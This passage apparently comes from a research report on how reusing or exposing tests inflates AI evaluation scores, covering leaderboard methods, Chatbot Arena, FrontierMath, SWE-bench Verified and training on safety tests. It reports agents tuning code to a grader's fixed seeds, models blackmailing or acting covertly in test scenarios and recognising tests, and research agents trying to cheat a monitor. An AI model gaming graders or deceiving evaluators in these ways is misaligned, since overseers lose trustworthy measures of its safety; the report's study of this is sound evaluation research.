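3. If the rate beats the best published rate by more than the step, the evaluator publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old best rate.

A developer whose latest change helped slightly by luck therefore sees the same score as before and can't use it to guide the next change. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best published score grows at most as the cube root of (log k)/n, however the developer chooses its candidates. They also tried their voting attack on 4,000 random labels. The ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became far too good, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias.

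They also give a version that calculates the step from the differences between two candidates' results. For two candidates that differ on 18 of 400 attacks, the step is about 1.1 points, so a developer whose best score is 40 successful attacks would have to get down to 35 before the evaluator reported anything. This filter is fairly loose. For one comparison, it corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, so roughly one in seven equally unsafe candidates would pass by luck.

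The Ladder also relies on the evaluator knowing which submissions come from the same contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A developer whose three product teams each submit their own candidates and receive a separate running best score would be in much the same position as a contestant with three accounts.

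Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) went further in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* and returned only one bit per submission, "improved" or "not improved". AI research agents building models on eight datasets did at least as well with this single bit as with full scores. This is encouraging for an evaluator that wants to reveal little. But the guaranteed margins of error are still wide. For 50 submissions and 5,000 items, the margin was about 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. For 400 items, the same formula gives about 8.5 and 17 points.

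With either method, a developer can still benefit from picking the best of many candidates. Blum and Hardt proved that when k candidates are scored on n test examples, no way of reporting scores can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the developer fixes all the candidates in advance. The evaluator has to test the winner on new attacks to find out how much of its score was luck.

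### What happened on Kaggle and ImageNet

Researchers who looked for this kind of overfitting in real machine-learning work found surprisingly little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants submit predictions for prizes or practice. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which it uses to rank them at the end. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores should have been clearly better than their private ones.

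Roelofs and colleagues found that public and private scores matched closely in the competitions scored by accuracy, some of which drew up to 35,000 submissions. The top 10% of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under one percentage point. They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable, which challenges the case for restricting developers' access to scores.

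Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and retested a wide range of models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The newer models lost less than the older ones, which is evidence against severe overfitting because the newer models had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

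The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They had asked several people whether each photograph showed the intended object. When they selected the photographs with the most agreement, models' average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the level of agreement in the original test, it was about 12 points lower. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new photographs by the same amount.

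Recht and colleagues carefully tried to reproduce the old tests, yet models scored more than 10 points lower on their new ImageNet test. An evaluator that writes new attacks for a retest may easily make them harder or easier than the old ones. It could then wrongly conclude that a thorough developer overfit to the old attacks, or that a careless one did not. The evaluator can check whether the old and new attacks are equally hard by running the unrepaired model on both sets.

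### Whether the same reasons apply to safety tests

The most obvious reason for these good results is the size of the tests. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could use it to evaluate more than 257,000 models of typical accuracy, all fixed in advance, and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. On a test of 400 attacks, the standard error of a single score is larger than one percentage point.

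Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test, and many safety tests are far smaller. The AI Safety Institute's early biology test had 101 questions. Five of the Kaggle competitions scored on accuracy had unusually large gaps between public and private scores, and in three of them one part of the test had between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as clear cases of overfitting, because small tests are noisy. Their study therefore offers little reassurance about overfitting on tests as small as most safety tests.

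In safety tests too, similarity between models probably limits how much a developer can gain by picking among candidates, because candidates from one developer share most of their training and will fail on many of the same attacks.

Researchers' working habits may also protect them. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. A developer that compares finished candidates may be doing the same, but one that reads a breakdown by category after every run and responds to each small change is not.

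Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are usually simple. One AI agent searched for a good model using scores on a validation set. A second agent received only the training data and a 32-token description of the first agent's method, and it largely matched the result. A description that short can contain little information about individual test items. The argument applies well to a developer that improves safety by changing a general training method, but not to one that blocks a list of 40 attacks, because any description of that fix has to describe the attacks themselves.

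Kaggle contestants also saw much less than some developers do. Kaggle published the test questions without the answers and returned only total scores on the public part, whereas some developers receive transcripts of their models' failures. Kaggle also decided the winners on the private part, so a contestant who overfitted was likely to lose. A developer loses nothing by overfitting if nobody plans to retest its model on new attacks.

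Access and incentives seem to strongly affect whether agents overfit. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted reliably. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their score was more than 10% better on data they could see than on data they couldn't. The same kind of agent had behaved well with limited access and a neutral instruction.

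A developer that sees only a few total scores will probably distort a safety test's results slightly. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies are good evidence that repeated testing doesn't always make a test worthless, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when a developer can see its model's individual failures or the test items themselves.

### An experiment with an exposed grader

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison, using AI agents that write a program, receive a score from an automatic grader and try to improve it over many rounds. In the exposed condition, the agents could read the grader's source code, including its fixed test cases, and their instructions encouraged them to do so. In the protected condition, software blocked access to the code, and the agents received the task description and their scores.

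The main task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The original grader used five fixed signals, each of a different type. After each run, the researchers scored the final program on 25 new signals of the same five types, and then on 20 signals from a wider range of types with unfamiliar kinds of noise. They tested CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and their own system, EvoTrias, with three runs in each condition. Higher scores are better.

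| System | Grader's code | Original signals | New signals, same types | Wider range of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

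On average, seeing the grader's code raised the score by 0.093 on the original signals, 0.052 on new signals of the same types, and only 0.009 on the wider range. A little under half of the apparent gain therefore came from tuning to the five particular signals. Most of the rest was a real improvement, but only on the types of signal in the test. EvoTrias and the four-agent version of CORAL did slightly worse on the wider range after seeing the code. The single CORAL agent kept about half of its gain there, so it evidently learned something useful about the task from the grader.

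One of the exposed programs guessed which of the grader's five types a signal belonged to and applied a procedure tuned for that type. It also set the last value of its output to make one of the grader's penalties zero. According to a comment in the code, the agent had tuned the program "against the grader's fixed seeds", the numbers from which the grader generated its signals. The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the wider range.

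The experiment is small, with three runs per condition, and Ai and colleagues have a stake in the result because protecting the grader is part of the system they propose. Exposure gave the agents both the scoring rule and the test cases, so the comparison can't show how much harm each would do alone. An evaluator deciding whether to disclose its method but not its test cases would most need to know those separate effects.

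It is also hard to guess which solutions have overfitted. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents working on recordings of Quran recitation, the researchers expected the solution written by OpenAI's Codex not to carry over to new data, but the core of its algorithm carried over best. They now recommend scoring every final program on data that the agents have never accessed.

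Ai and colleagues found that on one task, Circle Packing, seeing the grader's code changed the score by less than 1%. The agents had to fit 26 circles into a square as efficiently as possible, and the grader checks the same arrangement the task asks for, so there are no new cases on which a good solution could fail. A few safety findings are like this. When CAISI gave OpenAI a working attack on two particular flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the aim was to fix those two flaws, so rerunning the attack was a fair test of whether OpenAI had fixed them, although it would have been a poor test of whether the product had others.

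## What happened when AI companies could see or repeat capability tests

The best-documented cases of AI companies seeing or repeating an outside test involve capability benchmarks, the published tests of skills such as mathematics and coding that companies quote when they launch a model. These cases are an imperfect guide to safety tests. Leaked answers make a model look better on a benchmark, so benchmarks are more comparable to safeguard tests than to tests of dangerous skills. Many companies and researchers also run the same benchmarks for years, which gives outsiders a fair chance of noticing a suspicious score, while a safety test may have one evaluator and one published result. A poor safety result may also delay a launch, whereas a company with a poor benchmark score loses some publicity.

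The cases are therefore better evidence of what companies do with access than of how far a safety score would move.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula gives every model a strength and assumes that a model with strength a beats one with strength b in a/(a + b) of their battles. On LMArena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 10 points means winning just over 51%.

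Companies can also enter models they have not released. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference adds that the company with 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

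The two sides disagree about how much this selection raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and found that picking the best of 20 added about 50 points. The paper's summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which looks like a leftover from an earlier simulation. LMArena's operators criticized that earlier simulation in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, because it drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

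These figures measure partly different things. LMArena simulated identical models, so its 11-point gain is entirely luck. The simulation that produced the 50-point gain used variants that differed in true strength, so part of that gain comes from finding a better model, which LMArena considers what a benchmark is meant to do.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete there, and they entered two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error (roughly 21 points either way) overlapped. If these are 95% margins, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But a company that may keep its best score benefits from this noise. By a rough calculation,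 the highest score among 27 identical copies with these margins would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the higher-scoring version was probably better at winning votes.

Private testing also gave companies the test items. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt from that model's battles. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google's 19.2%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. In January 2025, users repeated 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 word for word, or 9%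 counting near-duplicates.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained a small Cohere model three times with the same budget, varying only the share of Arena data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and GPT-4o chose the better answer to each prompt. They also tested each version on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

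| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human voters, though the researchers report that its rankings correlate 98.6% with the site's. The comparison with MMLU is a bigger weakness. A model could become much better at conversation without answering more exam questions correctly, so the MMLU score can't show whether the model learned to please Arena voters or to answer people's questions well. Testing it on new prompts from users of another chatbot would have been a better check.

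LMArena denied favouring anyone. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and it allowed any developer to test as many variants as the site could handle. It also pointed out that it published a score only for the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first replies avoided the main complaint, that a company could try dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

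LMArena's best argument is that people keep voting after a model's release. Votes on new prompts work like a retest and help correct a lucky score, but the correction is only gradual if the old votes still count. After 3,000 lucky votes and 3,000 new ones, about half of the undeserved gain remains.

The operators first proposed to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule they adopted on 18 September 2025 applies to every model they tested anonymously before its release, and the model's score is tagged "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in. The tag is an improvement, but readers still can't tell from it how many variants the company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to go further by setting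 a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

Meta's 27 variants are strong evidence of selection, but how much selection helped Meta is much less certain because the operators did not publish the other variants' scores. With this many variants and votes, luck alone probably adds about 10 to 20 points. Any gain beyond that would reflect real differences between the variants, including differences that only Arena voters care about. The training experiment shows that Arena data could have helped a company do better on the site, but it is not evidence that Meta or anyone else used the data that way.

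### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with expert mathematicians, and OpenAI paid for most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and could read them and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems.

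The public learned this in stages. Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or who could read them, while OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved 25% of the benchmark (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI explained OpenAI's access only after criticism in January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement either.

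In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, it could still use the problems to choose between candidate models or to decide which kinds of mathematics its next model needs more training on. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as believing OpenAI's reported score but being unable to vouch for it before a test on held-out problems.

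In its own test of o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI found that the model scored lower than OpenAI had claimed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, given the model more computing power, or run it on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used. The lower score therefore does not prove that OpenAI's access inflated the first one.

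A better check is to compare models' scores on problems OpenAI could see with their scores on problems it couldn't. By early 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and only the problem statements for the other 53. In Tier 4, an extra-hard set of 48, it had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld both the problems and solutions for the other 20. Epoch AI has reported results on this split for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

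| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the Tier 4 solutions, they should have done better on the 28 problems it could see than on the 20 hidden ones. All three did worse. Epoch AI correctly concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but this does not rule out a benefit from access. The hidden problems are probably easier, which could hide such a benefit. Researchers could check this by testing models from companies that have seen neither group of problems. If those models also did about twice as well on the hidden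 problems, the hidden problems are easier, and researchers could then look for any remaining advantage that only OpenAI's models have.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions it didn't have. Epoch AI notes that neither of this model's differences is statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, though, the data are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about 4 points to an advantage of about 25. OpenAI could also read those 53 problems, and a company with good mathematicians can work out many of the answers itself.

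Epoch AI's tests of OpenAI's models have made the hidden Tier 4 problems less secret. After technical trouble with its usual set-up, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the text of those problems passed through OpenAI's computers. There is no sign that OpenAI kept or used the text. But the later GPT-5.4 Pro comparison depends on OpenAI not having done so, as well as on Epoch AI keeping the problems secret.

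Secrecy did not prevent another kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, so this was legitimate, but the problem tested something different from what its author intended.

All these comparisons used a flawed version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update, released on 12 June 2026, to address errors in 42% of the problems. The update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. OpenAI had been able to read most of the problems and solutions for well over a year by then, so a developer's access to a test evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes its errors quickly.

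Genuine progress is the best explanation of the rising scores on Tier 4, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved more than half of the problems that OpenAI had no solutions to, which memorised solutions can't explain. Genuine progress is also likely on Tiers 1–3, but the scores there are also consistent with a sizeable benefit from access. The held-out problems can't be used to confirm the 25% that OpenAI claimed for o3 in December 2024, because Epoch AI had not finished preparing them at the time.

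Epoch AI has since tried a different way to keep answers from leaking. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a newer benchmark of 68 problems that nobody was known to have solved by August 2026. Models trained only on earlier material therefore had no solutions to memorise. As people and models publish solutions, Epoch AI can compare later models on the problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

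### SWE-bench Verified and the answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was entirely public. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks from an earlier benchmark. Each task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the project's code from before the repair, and it passes if its repair satisfies automatic checks it isn't shown. The reports, the checks and the human programmers' repairs have all been online for years.

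By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible. That February, it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which attributed the slowdown to two problems with the test.

It began with 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

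- **Checks that were too narrow (35.5%).** These required details that a correct repair did not need. In one task, the checks looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair under any other name would fail.
- **Checks that were too wide (18.8%).** These tested for things the description never asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its checks came from a repair that had fixed three.
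- **Other faults (5.1%).**

OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit may include more. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

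Yet models solved some of the tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one of those 31, the hidden checks required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting anyway and included the detail that Django, the project in question, added it in about version 4.1. A badly written check can thus unintentionally reveal a leak, because a model is unlikely to pass it without inside knowledge.

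OpenAI then looked for such knowledge systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, checks and official repair for each task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models turned out to know some tasks in detail:

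- OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given a short piece of one description, produced the exact repair.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one repair had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the repair, down to the line numbers.

This is very direct evidence of contamination, but a model's ability to recall a task does not prove that the company trained it on the benchmark itself. The models may have learned the repairs from the projects' own public pages, which a company building a coding model would normally include in its training data. OpenAI does not report what share of the 500 tasks each model could recall, or how the models would have scored without that recall. If GPT-5.2 relied on memory for all 31 of the near-impossible tasks it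 solved, those tasks would account for about 6 percentage points of its score. Memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

OpenAI has stopped reporting results on this benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and less severe, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

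Of the cases here, SWE-bench Verified gives the clearest evidence that models were trained on test items, almost certainly by accident in many instances. This almost certainly happened to models from at least three companies. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, which is plausible for the last few points before the plateau but harder to confirm. The audit does not show that the large gains of earlier years came from memorization, since models have to write working code to pass the many sound tasks.

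### Whether private benchmarks last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that private ones were about as saturated as public ones. It did not find that secret items keep a benchmark useful for longer, although the cases above might suggest they would.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues measure this by dividing the gap between the first- and fifth-highest model scores by its statistical uncertainty. They call the result R and calculate a saturation index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large. They base the uncertainty on the square root of the number of items instead of the full number to keep huge benchmarks from dominating.

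If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a benchmark of 400 items, the index is about 0.86, which the researchers would call high saturation. With the same scores on 10,000 items, it is about 0.47, or moderate. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, although this is partly built into the formula. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated than newer ones, but the trend in the simple comparison was not statistically significant.

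Saturation and contamination are different problems. Suppose an evaluator gives the hidden test of 400 attacks to five companies whose models have not trained on the attacks, and each company's safeguards stop nearly all of them. The test is saturated because it can't rank the five models, but every score is true. Now suppose all five models are mediocre and one has trained on the attacks. That model scores far better than the others, so the test doesn't look saturated, but the model's score is false. If all five had trained on the attacks, the test would be both saturated and contaminated, and the scores would look just like those in the first case.

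Keeping test items secret probably won't prevent saturation, because models that really improve will also cluster near the top of a secret test. Secrecy does give readers more reason to trust the scores. In a safety test, where the best outcome is for every model to pass, saturation may even be welcome, but only if the developers had not seen the items.

The study is also weak evidence even about saturation, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even the best possible result for secrecy, with none of those four highly saturated, would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the 29 saturated benchmarks were spread at random among the 60, all four private ones would escape about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues write that they reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but it would be more accurate to say that they could not tell. They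 also took a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so they did not directly measure how fast any benchmark saturated.

Their practical advice is easier to accept. They warn benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone, and they recommend larger tests, regular replacement of items and rotating hidden subsets. Chatbot Arena's repeated prompts and the testing of FrontierMath on OpenAI's own website both suggest that tests become less secret as they are used.

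The saturation study can't show whether selection, training on test items or genuine progress brought the top scores together, because any of them could. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to compare scores on items the developer has seen with scores on items it hasn't, as Epoch AI did, with enough items of each kind and a check that both sets are equally hard.

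## What happens when a model is trained on safety tests

A model can pass a coding benchmark by memorizing the answers, but most tests of conduct and safeguards have no answers to memorize. A developer that trains on such a test is teaching its model how to act in a certain kind of situation, and can reasonably hope that the model will act the same way elsewhere. The score improves either way, but the model is safer and the score fairly accurate only if the behavior carries over to other situations.

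Researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI have trained models to behave better and then tested them in situations the training didn't cover. Some of the training carried over well, and some hardly at all.

### Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. Anthropic measured it with three tests that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

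The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios closely modeled on the tests. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave, but its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

Next they kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. When generating the new responses, they told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed this instruction before training. The new responses tended to explain why the bad option was wrong, while the old ones had often just ignored it. Training on the new responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

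Finally, they changed the situation by using "difficult advice" data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude what to do. Claude has no tools and takes no action, so these conversations look very little like the tests. A small amount of this data worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios.

| Training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
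| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models differed more on an automated audit that covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

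Anthropic trained only two of its released models on such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Still, a reader who had seen only the blackmail score could have misjudged Sonnet 4.5.

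Anthropic's researchers knew how the tests worked, wrote their own training scenarios in the same style, and could run the tests as often as they liked to find out which data worked best. They did not train on the test items. If an evaluator hides its items but explains its method in detail and scores every candidate model, a developer would have most of what it needs to do the same.

### OpenAI's training against covert actions

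OpenAI and Apollo Research got a much larger improvement on unfamiliar tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They wrote a short set of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and taught the models to reason about them before acting.

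They tested whether the training carried over on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these with different methods so that they would not resemble the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations chosen to represent real use of ChatGPT, in which a model might, for instance, falsely claim to have improved a user's code. Deception fell by just over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently and that the two improvements aren't directly comparable. Still, the improvement was far smaller on the test closest to ordinary use, and OpenAI does not fully understand why.

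One possible reason is that the models recognised the more artificial tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. The models also showed more awareness of being tested after the anti-scheming training. OpenAI accepts that this could explain some of the reduction, so the thirtyfold figure probably overstates how much the models would improve in real use.

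The tests were new to the models, but OpenAI could see them. Apollo led the evaluations and also built training environments, and the two teams shared both the training and the test datasets. A joint research project would hardly work without sharing, and nothing suggests that OpenAI tuned the models to the test environments, but the result is still not the same as one from a test set hidden from OpenAI.

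### AI agents that fixed ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten failures in a small open model, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again.

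The agents saw the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve on and the scores, but none of the test items. The study also reports results from tests the agents did not use in their search, which are easy to confuse with the results on those benchmarks.

| Test | How the agents or researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per failure | The agents tried to raise these scores | Scores rose for all ten failures |
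| A held-out benchmark per failure | The agents never saw it; the researchers used it to choose which leading method to test further | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten |
| Petri, an audit in which an AI model invents new scenarios and talks to the target | Neither the agents nor the researchers used it to choose a method | Safer for almost every failure and length of conversation |
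| Comparison with human researchers | It used the benchmarks the agents had been optimising | The agents won on all seven failures compared |
| Repair of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | The agent tried to raise its score on a Petri audit | 65%, against 72% for the released model |

The Petri results in the third row are the best evidence that the repairs carried over. The held-out benchmarks are nearly as good as evidence. For some failures, though, the researchers could not find a separate benchmark, so they held back part of one the agents were already using. The held-out test for power seeking, for example, uses different games from the same collection.

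The comparison with humans is weaker evidence about carry-over. The 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, had up to eight hours to write each idea and received no scores, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. Part of the agents' lead may simply come from repeated access to the test.

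The Claude Opus 4.8 result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent had spent 60 hours optimising for a Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an unseen test.

Even when a repair carried over to other tests, the gain was sometimes much smaller. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on the optimised benchmarks. In the Petri audit, which scores conversations from 1 (safest) to 10, it improved the model's score only from 7.5 to 5.7. The repair for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, lowered the audit score much further, from 8.7 to 2.1.

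For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited some of the less successful methods. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, about the same as the winner. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5, achieving 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. The agents' later efforts raised the benchmark scores but produced little further improvement that the audit could detect. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed. If the pattern holds for developers, they would get most of the real benefit from the first rounds of feedback.

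The repairs also made all ten reported models worse at following detailed instructions, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points on a test of this skill. The study's check on general ability missed these losses because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor caught agents trying to cheat with 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten cases, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on a leaderboard, but none of the methods that copied a format did.

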